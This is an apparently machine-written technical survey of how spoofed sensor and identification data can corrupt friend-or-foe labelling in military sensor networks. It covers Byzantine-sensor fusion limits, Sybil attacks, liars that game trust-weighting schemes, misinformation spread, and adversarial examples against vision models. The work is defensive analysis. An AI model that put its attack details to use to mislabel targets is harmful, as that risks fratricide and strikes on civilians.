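# Spoofed sensor and identification data in the Internet of Battlefield Things

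## The networks, the labels they give and the ways to falsify them

The Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) is a military network of sensors, vehicles, weapons, wearables and borrowed civilian devices that share data and partly act on it automatically. One use of the network is to classify each observed object as friend, foe or neutral. A commander may then act on that label without ever having seen the object, so an enemy who can change the label does not need to destroy the sensor. An enemy can do this by spoofing, which means supplying false data that a receiver accepts as genuine. The false data can come from a captured or hacked device inside the network, or from hostile equipment outside it that looks, sounds or transmits like friendly equipment.

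### The idea, and how much of it exists

Much of the research agenda goes back to a planning meeting that the US Army Research Laboratory held in November 2015. Kott, Swami and West (2016) wrote up its conclusions in *The Internet of Battle Things*. They expected a future brigade's network to have several orders of magnitude more nodes than any in current use. Their figure of a million things per square kilometre applies only to a brigade fighting in a megacity and using the civilian devices already there. The meeting's participants proposed it as a reasonable target for research. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, later supported it with little more than the remark that one apartment building can contain thousands of connected things.

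At anything near that scale, people cannot check the data by hand. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) assumes that the things will far outnumber the humans available to oversee them. Kott and colleagues thought that human attention would run out before bandwidth did, and the meeting's participants guessed that software would have to compress the data by some fifteen orders of magnitude. Layers of "information brokers" would do this, each combining and interpreting what it received before passing it up. They conceded that this makes the underlying data harder to find. That is a serious problem when data may be spoofed, because the person who reads "friendly vehicle" on a screen may be several layers away from the image or echo behind it.

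In March 2017, Army Contracting Command's notice *Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)* (2017) invited universities and companies to join a research alliance. It warned that the Army would need to use things it does not control and to "accommodate deceptive data". The University of Illinois was chosen to lead the alliance, with $25 million for the first five years of a possible ten, and worked with the Army Research Laboratory and six other universities and institutes. The alliance sorted networks by colour. Blue networks are secure and military-owned, gray ones are often civilian and of uncertain trustworthiness, and red ones belong to the adversary. According to the plan as reproduced by DEFTECH (2017), a North Carolina state site on defence technology, one of the alliance's research areas was analysing data that may be a mixture of "trusted and suspect".

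US military writing also uses the three colours for the objects that a network observes. An object's colour is separate from the colour of the device that observes it. For example, a blue camera can report a red tank as blue.

Kott and colleagues treated the enemy as already partly inside the network and called attackers its "uninvited part-owners", mostly because of how devices are connected. A friendly force that uses a city's civilian devices connects itself to them, and through them to whatever the enemy has connected. The U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* (2017) says that ownership boundaries will also be "diverse and transient" and that deception "will be the norm". Kott turned this into a design rule, under which the designer assumes that enemy malware gets in and that at least one computer on any given device is known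 or suspected to be compromised. This planning assumption isn't based on a count of real intrusions, but there is a practical argument for it, since jamming or radio silence will often cut a device off from any central security team that could inspect it. *Security for Resilient IoBT Systems* (2019) likewise concludes that a force has to establish trust in each asset individually.

The US Army's closest equivalent to an IoBT in late 2026 is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a common network and data platform that replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. Two divisions tested prototypes for ten months. When that phase ended in July, one of the division commanders described the system as "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army leaders*). NGC2 has four layers. In September, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2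 capabilities* that the corps was receiving only the infrastructure and transport layers. The data and application layers, where fusion and labelling would probably happen, will come later. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is due to receive all four. Its commander hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2027 but said this depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army has also budgeted for a first division to receive the production version that year (Breaking Defense, 2026).

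None of these accounts describes borrowed civilian sensors, let alone a million borrowed devices per square kilometre. But one part of the vision, the automatic link between sensing and shooting, already exists. The U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* describes an exercise in Hawaii in February 2026. An AI system streamlined the targeting data from different sensors, and artillery units passed fire missions digitally from sensor to gun, along a path that a false label could also take.

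### One vehicle, from sensor to decision

Suppose an enemy vehicle approaches a friendly position by road at night. A roadside acoustic sensor picks up its engine, a drone's thermal camera records its heat and a radar receives its echo. An object's signature is the set of measurable traits by which it can be recognised (appearance, heat, radar echo, sound, radio emissions). Because the enemy controls the vehicle, they can feed these sensors false data without hacking anything. One way is imitation, which means giving an enemy object or device the signature of a friendly or neutral one.

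The next step is detection, in which software separates the vehicle from the background. An attacker can try to make the software miss the object (hiding) or report one that doesn't exist (fabrication). A decoy with a heater inside is an old form of fabrication.

After detection, a model trained on labelled examples assigns the object to a class and attaches a score. At this stage the attacker aims for relabelling, in which the software finds the object but gives it the wrong class. One tool for this is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. An adversarial patch is a printed or inserted pattern, confined to one area, that an attacker has optimised to mislead a vision model. The attacker can also act months before the vehicle appears, through data poisoning, which corrupts the data the model learns from rather than the data it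 later classifies.

Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, recalled that researchers first treated adversarial examples as an amusement. Later experiments showed that the attacks can work in real settings, need no insider knowledge of the model and are very hard to detect in isolation. Kott and Stump therefore looked for robustness in the surrounding system, where other models and other kinds of data can check any one model's output.

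A vision model typically recognises a type of vehicle, so to label a vehicle "foe", somebody has to assume that only the enemy drives that type. This assumption is a weaker link at this step, and it can fail without any adversarial pattern, either when both sides use the same exported vehicle or when one side has captured the other's.

Fusion then combines the three sensors' reports into one estimate or label. How exposed this step is depends on where the processing happens. *The Internet of Things* (2018), an overview of secure data processing, covers three architectures. In a centralised one, a single entity processes all the data from all the devices, so an analyst could in principle check the original thermal image. In a parallel one, the devices process their own data and send results to a fusion centre. This saves bandwidth, but the centre may receive only "friendly, 90 per cent" and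 would then have no way to distinguish an error from a deliberately false report. In a fully distributed architecture, devices exchange results with their neighbours with no centre, so a false report can spread without any one device holding the full set of reports.

Theorists usually model the worst case as a Byzantine sensor, one that may report anything at all, including lies coordinated with other sensors.

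Finally, a person or an automatic rule uses the fused label to decide whether to fire, hold fire or look again. Kott and colleagues considered humans the elements of the network most susceptible to deception, and added that soldiers use the network less well if they merely suspect its information, even wrongly. A spoofer can therefore benefit from a reputation for spoofing. *Resiliency*, a statement of the IoBT REIGN research alliance's goals, calls for a system that handles uncertainty at this step by acting quickly when confidence is high, and slowing down and recalibrating when the surroundings change.

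### Coded replies and signatures

The example so far has not included a request for the vehicle to identify itself. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system for confirming that an object is friendly. In outline, an interrogator transmits a challenge, and a transponder on the friendly vehicle or aircraft uses a secret key to produce a coded reply. The interrogator then checks whether the reply is the one that a holder of the key would give.

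A valid reply to an IFF query proves that equipment holding a current key has answered. It is usually reasonable to infer that the equipment is still in friendly hands, although enemies have exploited IFF in past wars. A missing reply proves much less. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's key, or terrain or jamming may have blocked the signal. An ally may use an incompatible system, and most civilian vehicles carry no military transponder at all. An IFF query can therefore return only "friend" or "unknown", and a soldier who takes a missing reply to mean "foe" is making an assumption that the system does not support.

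A signature can supply positive evidence of a foe, for example when a radar's emissions match a type that only the enemy operates, but a match proves only resemblance. Signatures are also harder to replace than keys. If the enemy captures a key, the owner can issue a new one and make the old one useless, but the owner cannot easily change how its trucks sound once the enemy has learned the sound. Both methods identify civilians poorly, because civilians have no key to answer with and have much the same signature as an enemy in an ordinary pickup.

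### Who can falsify what

Kott and colleagues listed four ways to corrupt information in an IoBT: altering it with malware, inserting rogue devices into the network, intercepting and changing it in transit, and presenting false information to the sensors. Changing messages in transit is the most familiar, and standard cryptography addresses it by making any alteration evident. But a cryptographic signature authenticates only the sender, so it doesn't help when a genuine device signs a false report or a working camera photographs a disguised truck. The table lists the remaining threats. A compromised device is a friendly device that the enemy has captured, hacked or altered and that still counts as a member of the network.

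| Threat | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Data corrupted | Defence that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised friendly device | Physical capture, or a way in through its software | How the device reports; its keys may come with it | Whatever the device measures or forwards, including its own identity and position | Attestation; comparison with other sensors; disconnection |
| Rogue device inserted into the network | A radio or civilian link to the network, and acceptance as a member | Message formats and rules for joining | The pool of reports, which gains false ones, perhaps under many identities | Authentication on entry; physical fingerprinting; little weight for newcomers |
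| Enemy object imitating a friendly signature | None to the network; presence in front of its sensors | Which traits the sensors measure; for optimised patterns, something about the model | The measurement itself, before any device has processed it | Several kinds of sensor; models trained to resist altered inputs; a coded reply |

Attestation is a check in which a device proves to another that it is running unaltered software. Physical fingerprinting, which Kott and colleagues proposed for whole networks, compares a device with a record of its normal physical behaviour, such as its pattern of power consumption. Both check only the device, so they do not protect against imitation, in which working devices accurately report what the enemy has shown them. Similarly, hardening a classifier against adversarial patches gives no protection if malware then rewrites its output. An army that has tested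 only one of these defences has therefore covered only one row of the table. Where devices are plentiful, an army can also discard the suspect ones.

The knowledge column needs a finer scale because experimental results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker uses no knowledge of the model's inner workings but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the model's general design or the kind of data it was trained on, but not of its parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge often relies on transfer, which means that an attack built against one model also works on another. The term is also used when an attack built on a computer works in the physical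 world.

No army lets its opponent query its target-recognition software, but an enemy could still learn about the model by capturing a device that runs it. Kott argued that battlefield AI must run on small sensors, robots and handheld radios, because the enemy's interference will limit access to distant computers. If so, the model sits on the devices an enemy is most likely to capture, and one captured device could turn a black-box problem into nearly a white-box one. In that case, a laboratory result that assumes full knowledge of the model is pessimistic but not absurd.

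### Six confusions and one threshold

With three true identities and three possible labels, there are six ways to be wrong.

| True identity | False label | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Foe | Troops fire on their own side |
| Friend | Neutral | The unit drops out of the friendly picture; others neither support it nor coordinate fire around it |
| Neutral | Foe | Troops attack civilians or a party outside the war |
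| Neutral | Friend | Outsiders gain trust or access; commanders count on help that will not come |
| Foe | Friend | The enemy passes the defences and may receive friendly data |
| Foe | Neutral | The enemy moves under the protection owed to civilians |

The errors that pull hardest against each other are foe taken for friend and friend taken for foe. To see why, let *p* be the probability, given all the reports, that the approaching vehicle is hostile, and suppose for simplicity that it is otherwise friendly. Let *F* be the cost of firing on a friend and *M* the cost of letting an enemy through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Firing is the less costly choice when

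*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If killing a friend is nine times as bad as missing an enemy, the threshold is 0.9. For a crew guarding an ammunition depot against explosive drones, the ratio might well be reversed, which would lower the threshold to 0.1. Raising the threshold means fewer friends are killed but more enemies are missed, and only better evidence reduces both errors at once.

Spoofing makes the conflict worse. Suppose genuine evidence puts an enemy vehicle at *p* = 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1 that it is hostile. If the threshold is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, false evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of 3.6 is enough to bring the vehicle below it. If the threshold is 0.1, the false evidence must cut the odds by a factor of 291. Now suppose an attacker wants the other side to shoot one of its own vehicles, which genuine evidence puts at *p* = 0.03. The attacker must then raise the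 odds by a factor of 3.6 at the low threshold and 291 at the high one. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a cautious setting makes it easier to pass off an enemy as a friend, while an aggressive one makes it easier to frame a friend as an enemy.

A force can ease the dilemma by setting two thresholds. It fires above the upper one, treats the object as friendly below the lower one, and gathers more evidence in between. Gathering evidence takes time, so an enemy who cannot pass as a friend may only need to be labeled "unknown" for the half-minute it takes to close the distance.

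### When false sources agree

More evidence helps only if the sources are independent, and an enemy inside the network can undermine that independence. Abdelzaher, Ayanian and colleagues (2018) held in *Toward an Internet of Battlefield Things* that the need for resilience against a much wider range of threats distinguishes an IoBT from civilian networks. Compromised sources that corroborate one another are one of these additional threats, since ordinary sensor faults are not coordinated.

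A fusion rule that treats reports as independent multiplies their odds. Suppose that, in the last example, three captured sensors each report mild evidence, 4 to 1, that the enemy vehicle is friendly. Together they count for 64 to 1. The vehicle's odds of being hostile fall from 32 to 1 to about 1 to 2, and *p* drops from 0.97 to 0.34, although no single report was extreme enough to attract attention. If the network also rates each sensor by how well it agrees with its neighbours, the captured sensors raise one another's ratings, and an uncompromised sensor that contradicts them may lose weight. In a Sybil attack, an attacker registers many false identities from a single radio and gets the same result without capturing three sensors.

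Kott and colleagues saw some hope in scale, because "lying consistently is difficult" when the sources are numerous and of many different kinds. This is plausible when an enemy has to fool a camera, a microphone and a radar at once, but less reassuring when the enemy has captured the devices. Captured devices can all be made to report the same false story, which only uncompromised sensors watching the same object would contradict. Kott and colleagues also doubted that anomaly detection would solve this problem, since a patient enemy can first get the defenders used to a pattern and then act within it. Any fusion rule therefore depends on a limit to the share of its sensors that the enemy controls, and theorists have calculated that limit for several kinds of network.

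## Theory of how many lying sensors a network can tolerate

Theorists usually start from a model called distributed detection, in which several sensors observe the same object, each makes its own yes-or-no decision, and a fusion centre combines the decisions into one. An enemy controls some of the sensors. The literature calls these sensors liars and the rest honest, regardless of how well each device works, so an honest sensor may still often be wrong.

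### The one-half limit

Let *p* now be the probability that an honest sensor is right about whether a vehicle is friend or foe, and let *α* be the share of sensors that invert their readings. An inverted reading is right only when the original was wrong, so a report picked at random is right with probability

(1 − *α*)*p* + *α*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.9 and a fifth of the sensors compromised, this comes to 0.74. With half of them compromised (*α* = 0.5), it is 0.5 for any *p*. The reports then give no information to a fusion centre that cannot tell the sensors apart, and improving the sensors or adding more would not help.

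Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, proved a more general version. Their sensors decide whether a signal is present or absent, which can stand for foe and friend here. A compromised sensor flips a "foe" report with probability *a* and a "friend" report with probability *b*. The centre goes blind when any given set of reports is equally likely for a friend and for a foe, and this happens at

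*α* = 1 / (*a* + *b*).

The smallest share of compromised sensors that can blind the centre is one half, when those sensors flip everything they report. A blind centre can only guess from what it knew beforehand, such as how often enemy vehicles use the road.

If fewer than half of the sensors lie, the centre can still reach any accuracy short of certainty, but it needs more sensors. A majority vote of nine honest sensors, each right 90 per cent of the time, is right with probability 0.999. If 40 per cent of the sensors invert their readings, the vote needs about 140 sensors to reach the same probability.

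When more than half of the sensors lie, constant inversion starts to work against the attacker. If 60 per cent of the sensors invert everything, the average report is right only 42 per cent of the time, and a centre that knows the share of liars can believe the opposite. To leave the centre with no information, the liars would have to flip five reports in six, which brings the average back to exactly one half. This may be why *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) found cases where liars do better by making their reports as uninformative as possible than by always inverting them. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a centre that treats fusion as a game, with neither side knowing the other's strategy, can decide correctly even when more than half of the sensors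 lie. This seems to break the limit, but it is possible because liars who misjudge the right flip rate leave some information in their reports.

The proof by Kailkhura and colleagues rests on several assumptions. Given the vehicle's true identity, the sensors err independently and at the same rate. The enemy has not compromised the centre and cannot alter messages from honest sensors. The centre knows what share of the sensors lie, but not which ones. Each lying sensor acts alone, using its own reading, and does not know the vehicle's true identity.

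The last of these assumptions, that the liars don't know the truth, fits a battlefield badly, because an enemy who has captured a roadside sensor usually knows whether the truck coming down the road is one of its own. Kailkhura and colleagues objected to earlier work that gave the liars perfect knowledge, since real attackers don't have it. Their objection is fair for a radio network in which everyone is trying to detect the same faint signal. Liars who know the truth never tell it by accident, so the average report is right with probability (1 − *α*)*p*. By the same reasoning as before, the blinding share, which doesn't depend on sensor quality in the original theorem, becomes 1 − 1/(2*p*). This is 44 per cent for sensors that are right 90 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent for cheap sensors that are right 60 per cent of the time.

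A third label helps against attackers who lie at random, but not against an enemy who swaps only the two labels it wants confused. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) found a "tremendous improvement" in security as the number of possible report values grows. If each lying sensor replaces its true reading with one of the other values at random, a simple calculation shows that two thirds of the sensors must lie to blind the centre when there are three values. However, the attackers in that study know neither the truth nor the thresholds that the sensors use to turn measurements into values. An enemy who knows what "friend", "foe" and "neutral" mean can swap the first two and leave the third alone. If honest sensors confuse friend and foe equally often in both directions, the centre again can no longer tell them apart once half the sensors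 lie.

### Nine sensors and one vehicle

The centre can learn nothing from its sensors when half of them are compromised, and a small network becomes unreliable well before that. Suppose nine sensors, each right 90 per cent of the time, vote on a vehicle that is a foe, and every compromised sensor reports "friend". The second column of the table gives the probability that the majority is right. The other two columns show what happens if the centre needs only three votes, instead of five, to call the vehicle a foe.

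| Compromised sensors | Vehicle is a foe, liars say "friend": majority is right | Same, but three "foe" votes are enough | Vehicle is a friend, liars say "foe": three "foe" votes are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.947 |
| 1 | 0.995 | over 0.999 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.974 | over 0.999 | 0.478 |
| 3 | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.991 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.948 | 0 |

If four of the nine sensors lie, the vote is correct only when all five honest sensors are right, which happens slightly more than half the time. If five lie, the four honest sensors cannot form a majority.

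Yet the third column shows that the reports still carry information when five of the nine sensors lie. A sensor that says "friend" about everything flips all of its "foe" reports and none of its "friend" reports, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and by the formula above all the sensors would have to lie this way to blind the centre. Every "foe" vote must have come from an honest sensor, so if the centre's rule is designed for this lie, it can require fewer "foe" votes. But the last column shows that if the liars switch to saying "foe" about friendly vehicles, three of them are then enough to get every friend labelled as an enemy. A rule that closely fits one lie is likely to be weak against the opposite one, and the centre has to use a rule chosen before the type of lie is known.

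Kailkhura and colleagues reached a related result for small networks. If the centre always uses a majority vote and the attacker knows this, then within certain limits on *α* the most damaging attack may be for the liars to flip only one kind of report. If the centre knows the attack and adapts its rule, the most damaging attack when fewer than half of the sensors lie is to flip every report. Testing a fusion rule only against sensors that flip every report may therefore miss the attack that hurts that rule most.

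Another approach is to drop the assumption that the centre cannot tell the sensors apart. López-Valcarce and Romero (2017) studied networks that monitor an area, and observed that an attacker with enough compromised sensors can make the probability of detection arbitrarily low. They proposed securing a small subset of the sensors, and designed several detectors that use these trusted nodes to limit the damage from the others. A designer can use their results to work out how many trusted nodes a given level of performance requires. The nine-sensor example suggests why a few may be enough. Three secured sensors voting alone would be right with probability 0.972, which is higher than the probability for all nine with three compromised. However, the army must know that those three are secure.

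### False position reports

Many devices report numbers rather than labels, such as a vehicle's position and speed. Recovering the true values when some sensors lie is called secure state reconstruction. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem for a target whose state (its position and velocity, for example) changes from moment to moment by a known linear rule. Each sensor measures some part of the state. Honest sensors measure it without error, while compromised ones may report anything. The attacker knows everything, including the model and the true state, and can coordinate all the compromised sensors.

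With *q* compromised sensors, the centre can recover the state if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2*q* were removed. Mao and colleagues took this theorem from earlier work. To see why the condition involves 2*q* sensors when only *q* are lying, suppose that without some set of 2*q* sensors, two different states, X and Y, would produce the same readings. Split that set into two halves. If the true state is X, the first half can report what it would have measured under Y. If the true state is Y, the second half can report what it would have measured under X. The centre receives the same data in both cases, with the first half supporting Y and the second supporting X, so it cannot tell which half is lying.

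The condition is also sufficient. If at most *q* sensors lie under each of two competing explanations, at most 2*q* sensors lie under at least one of them. All the other sensors are honest under both explanations, and if these are enough to determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

When every sensor sees the whole state, this requires at least 2*q* + 1 sensors, so again fewer than half can be lying. If two sensors disagree, something is wrong, but a third is needed to tell which of them to believe. The requirement is stricter when each sensor sees only part of the state. Mao and colleagues gave an example with six sensors, three measuring one coordinate and three the other. The network tolerates one lying sensor, because removing any two sensors still leaves at least one for each coordinate. If all six measured both coordinates, it would tolerate two. Adding ten more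 sensors for the first coordinate would not help, since two lying sensors could still make up a majority of the sensors for the second. The total number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of a network's resilience, which depends on the part of the state that the fewest sensors observe.

Even when the true state is recoverable in principle, finding it may take too long. The centre looks for the state in which the fewest sensors are lying, and the obvious method is to try every possible set of liars. With 20 sensors and three liars there are 1,140 sets, which a computer can check quickly, but with 100 sensors and ten liars there are about 17 trillion. Mao and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size unless P = NP. They showed that a fast method for secure state reconstruction would also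 find the solution with the fewest non-zero entries to any underdetermined set of linear equations, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

Checking in advance whether a network is resilient enough is also hard, and Mao and colleagues showed that the problem is coNP-complete. Naming 2*q* sensors whose loss would leave the state undetermined proves that a network is not resilient enough, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that a network is resilient. Their result also implies that it is hard to check certain conditions that earlier work set for networks without a fusion centre, where devices exchange reports only with their neighbours.

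The problem becomes tractable when enough sensors can each reconstruct part of the system's motion alone. A linear system's motion can be split into components, each with an associated number called an eigenvalue. If at least 2*q* + 1 sensors can each observe a given eigenvalue, each of them can work out that component independently. At least *q* + 1 of their results are then correct and therefore identical, so a majority vote finds the right one. If no eigenvalue is shared between independent directions of motion, this condition holds whenever reconstruction is possible.

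A vehicle crossing open ground at constant velocity doesn't meet that last requirement, because its north-south and east-west motion follow the same rule and share an eigenvalue. If every sensor reports a full position, the centre can still take a vote among 2*q* + 1 of them. If each sensor measures along only one axis, no single sensor can observe the eigenvalue, and a fast solution is no longer guaranteed. The problem may still be easy in practice. In the six-sensor example, which also lacks the guarantee, the centre could hold a separate vote on each coordinate.

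Some parts of a state can also resist attack better than others. In another of the paper's examples, with four sensors and one liar, the centre can recover one component by voting and another with a harder search, but it cannot recover a third. A well-informed attacker would target the third component, so a defender should add sensors for it.

The theorem assumes a worst-case attacker but favourable conditions in nearly every other respect. Real measurements contain noise, and a false report small enough to hide in it will go unnoticed, though it cannot move the estimate very far. Real drivers also brake and turn, so a centre that assumes steady motion may mistake an honest report of a sharp turn for a false one.

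### Learning which sensors to trust

In the models so far, the centre considers one object at a time and has no memory. In practice it receives reports on hundreds of objects and could learn which sensors tend to be right. It usually has no record of the truth, so it has to estimate the reliability of the sensors and the truth of their reports together. A typical method takes a majority vote on every object and scores each sensor by how often it agreed with the result. It then repeats the vote, giving more weight to sensors with higher scores, and rescores them until the answers stop changing. When no sensor lies, the best weights are given by the Chair–Varshney rule, which assigns a sensor that is right with probability *p* a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds of being right.

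This works well against clumsy liars. If four of the nine sensors give the wrong answer about every vehicle, the first vote is right 59 per cent of the time. Each honest sensor agrees with the result of that vote 69 per cent of the time, and each liar agrees 41 per cent of the time. On the second pass the liars' weights turn negative, so their votes count for the opposite of what they report, and the centre is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

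Liars can avoid this by telling the truth most of the time. The Byzantine sensors in *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* coordinate and sometimes report honestly so that the fusion centre does not detect them. Suppose that three of the nine sensors do this. They report 99 vehicles correctly, which they can do because the enemy knows which vehicles are its own, and then all report the hundredth, a foe, as a friend. The centre has rated each liar at 99 per cent, for a weight of 4.6, and each of the six honest sensors at 90 per cent, for a weight of 2.2. The liars' weights add up to 13.8 and the honest sensors' to 13.2, so the centre accepts the liars' report even if all six honest sensors are right. The weighting was meant to find the liars, but it gives them more influence than a plain majority vote, which would have been right with probability 0.886.

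The error comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. The centre's calculation compares the chance that six sensors with a 10 per cent error rate are all wrong at once with the chance that three with a 1 per cent error rate are. If the errors are independent, each probability is about one in a million. The calculation omits the true explanation, which is that one attacker controls all three sensors. If it included even a one-in-a-thousand chance that these three are acting together, and a far smaller chance that the other six are, it would favour the six by about 500 to 1. Knowing which groups to suspect is hard, because the three sensors had reported correctly until the hundredth vehicle.

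Capping the weights would also help, since no sensor could then build up more influence than a few others combined. So would checking the sensors against vehicles whose identity the army already knows. But the known vehicles are mostly its own, and a sensor that always says "friend" would pass that test perfectly. (How well trust scores do in working networks is a question for experiments.)

### Misinformation as a game

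A false report can also spread from device to device before it reaches any fusion centre. Abuzainab and Saad (2018), in *A Multiclass Mean-Field Game for Thwarting Misinformation Spread*, modelled this in an IoBT much as epidemiologists model a disease, counting a node as infected if it accepts a false report and forwards it. A node that receives information can accept it at once or hold it for checking, which takes time.

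The players in the game are the nodes, and each chooses how likely it is to accept information without checking it, with the aim of minimising a cost. One part of the cost is the gap between the quality of the node's information and a target. Quality rises with the number of uninfected neighbours that are transmitting and falls with infected neighbours and with delay. The other part is a penalty for being infected, which is higher for more important nodes. Because a large IoBT has too many nodes to model every interaction, each node responds to the average behaviour of the whole population, which makes this a "mean-field" game. The game is in equilibrium when no node can lower its cost by acting differently from others of its type.

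In the simulation, 40 per cent of the nodes were simple sensors with a single link and the rest had 10, 15 or 20 links. After 0.9 seconds, about 2 per cent of the simple sensors and less than 1 per cent of the better-connected nodes were infected. When the nodes accepted and forwarded everything, 45 per cent of the simple sensors and 95 to 98 per cent of the others were infected. A simulation with 10,000 nodes matched the mean-field result, which strictly holds only for an infinite number of nodes.

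These reductions are large, but it isn't clear how much of them is due to the game. At equilibrium, the simple sensors never accepted anything unchecked, and the other nodes did so only rarely, near the end. This is close to checking everything, and Abuzainab and Saad compared it only with a network that checks nothing. They also chose how accurate the checks were. A simple sensor's check was no better than chance, while the best-connected nodes let through one false report in ten.

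Checking also lowered information quality at the start, before there was any misinformation. Nodes with 20 links that checked reports had an information quality of 9.8, compared with 21 for nodes that accepted everything. By the end, the nodes that checked were at 3.6 and those that accepted everything were at −17. Checking helped in this simulation because the attack was heavy and constant. In a quiet period, the same rule would mostly delay true reports.

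The biggest limitation is that the attacker injects false information at a fixed rate and never adapts. A real enemy could look for a falsehood that passes the check on one device, and it would then pass on every device of the same type. The fusion games described earlier let the attacker choose a strategy, but they leave out the spread of false information from node to node. That spread also matters for voting, because if ten nodes forward one false report, a centre that does not trace its origin may count it as ten separate reports.

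### Whether consistent lies are difficult

Kott and colleagues saw some hope in the difficulty of lying consistently, and the theorems help to show when that difficulty protects a network. It does little against captured devices that send friend-or-foe labels, but it protects positions better, because a false track has to obey the laws of motion, stay close to what the uncompromised sensors report and look right from the location of each captured sensor. Mao and colleagues assumed an attacker who can do all of this perfectly, so their limit holds even if lying is easy, and any difficulty a real enemy has gives the defender extra protection. This is an argument for sending measurements to the centre instead of finished labels, where bandwidth allows, because a detailed lie gives the centre more to check.

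Adding sensors does not help much by itself, because the limits in this section concern the share of sensors that lie, and an enemy who finds a flaw in one model of sensor may gain control of every copy. A million devices that run the same software could in this respect be closer to one source than to a million. If the nine sensors are of three models, with three of each, one flaw lowers the probability that the majority vote is correct from 0.999 to 0.886, and a second lowers it to zero.

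Imitation breaks the assumption that honest sensors make independent errors. Suppose that each sensor of a certain type correctly identifies 90 per cent of enemy vehicles, that 5 per cent of enemy vehicles carry a disguise that fools every sensor of that type, and that the sensors' other errors are independent. A vote of nine such sensors is then right about an enemy vehicle with probability 0.95, rather than the 0.999 it would reach if all errors were independent, and a vote of a thousand would do no better. Whenever the disguise works, every sensor of that type gives the wrong answer, even though the enemy has compromised none of them. Only sensors that the disguise doesn't fool can correct the error, so against imitation the number of different kinds of sensor matters more than the number of sensors. How much protection each extra kind provides depends on how hard it is to build one object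 that deceives several kinds, which theory cannot determine.

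## Laboratory attacks on image recognition

A disguise that fools every sensor of one type is easiest to study with cameras, because researchers can alter stored images, run a recognition model on them and count the errors. These experiments are cheap and repeatable, but most involve no paint or vehicles, which limits what they can show about a tank on a real road.

### How small changes add up

Write an image as a list of pixel values *x*, each between 0 and 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the label that a model gives it. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that gives the image any label other than the true label *y*,

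*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*,

or one particular wrong label *t*,

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*.

In both cases *δ* has to stay within an allowed set, which represents what the attacker can do in practice. In most digital experiments the set contains every *δ* that changes no pixel by more than a small amount *ε*, so that a person notices little or nothing. An attacker who paints a vehicle can instead change the colours as much as they like, but only on the vehicle, and one coat of paint has to work from every angle and in every light.

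*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) also listed the weaker aim of lowering the model's confidence without changing the label. This may be enough to protect an enemy vehicle if the other side fires only when the model's confidence is high.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can matter. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score,

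*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*,

and its confidence that the object is a foe is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by *ε* and raises every input that has a negative weight by *ε*. Each of these changes lowers the score by *ε* times the size of the weight, so the total shift is

*ε*(|*w*₁| + … + |*wₙ*|).

A model with 10,000 inputs, about the number of pixels in a small grey image, might have weights that average 0.01 in size. Changing each input by 0.02 can then lower the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. A score of 1 would become −1, and the confidence in "foe" would fall from 73 per cent to 27 per cent. The odds would fall by a factor of 7.4, about twice the factor needed to save the enemy vehicle in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.9.

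Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If all the weights are 0.01 in size and each input moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.02, which changes the confidence by less than half a percentage point. A model that works well despite dust, rain and poor cameras may therefore still be easy to attack.

Many modern vision models, though nonlinear, respond roughly linearly to small changes in an image. The calculation that developers use to train a model can also show how changing each pixel would raise or lower the model's score. In a white-box attack, the attacker runs this calculation on the target model. In a black-box attack, they typically run it on other models they can inspect and hope the result also works on the target.

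### What the vehicle experiments measure

Passing an enemy vehicle off as a friendly one is relabelling with a chosen label. Most of the published experiments on vehicles measure hiding. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) traces this work to a camouflage pattern that was meant to keep detectors from finding the vehicle at all. (A detector is a model that draws a box around each object and labels it.)

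The usual measure is average precision (AP), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. AP rises when a detector finds more of the vehicles and falls when it reports vehicles that aren't there, so it isn't the percentage of vehicles found. It also doesn't distinguish well between attacks that hide a vehicle and attacks that get it mislabelled, because a car that the detector finds but calls a boat normally counts as a missed car.

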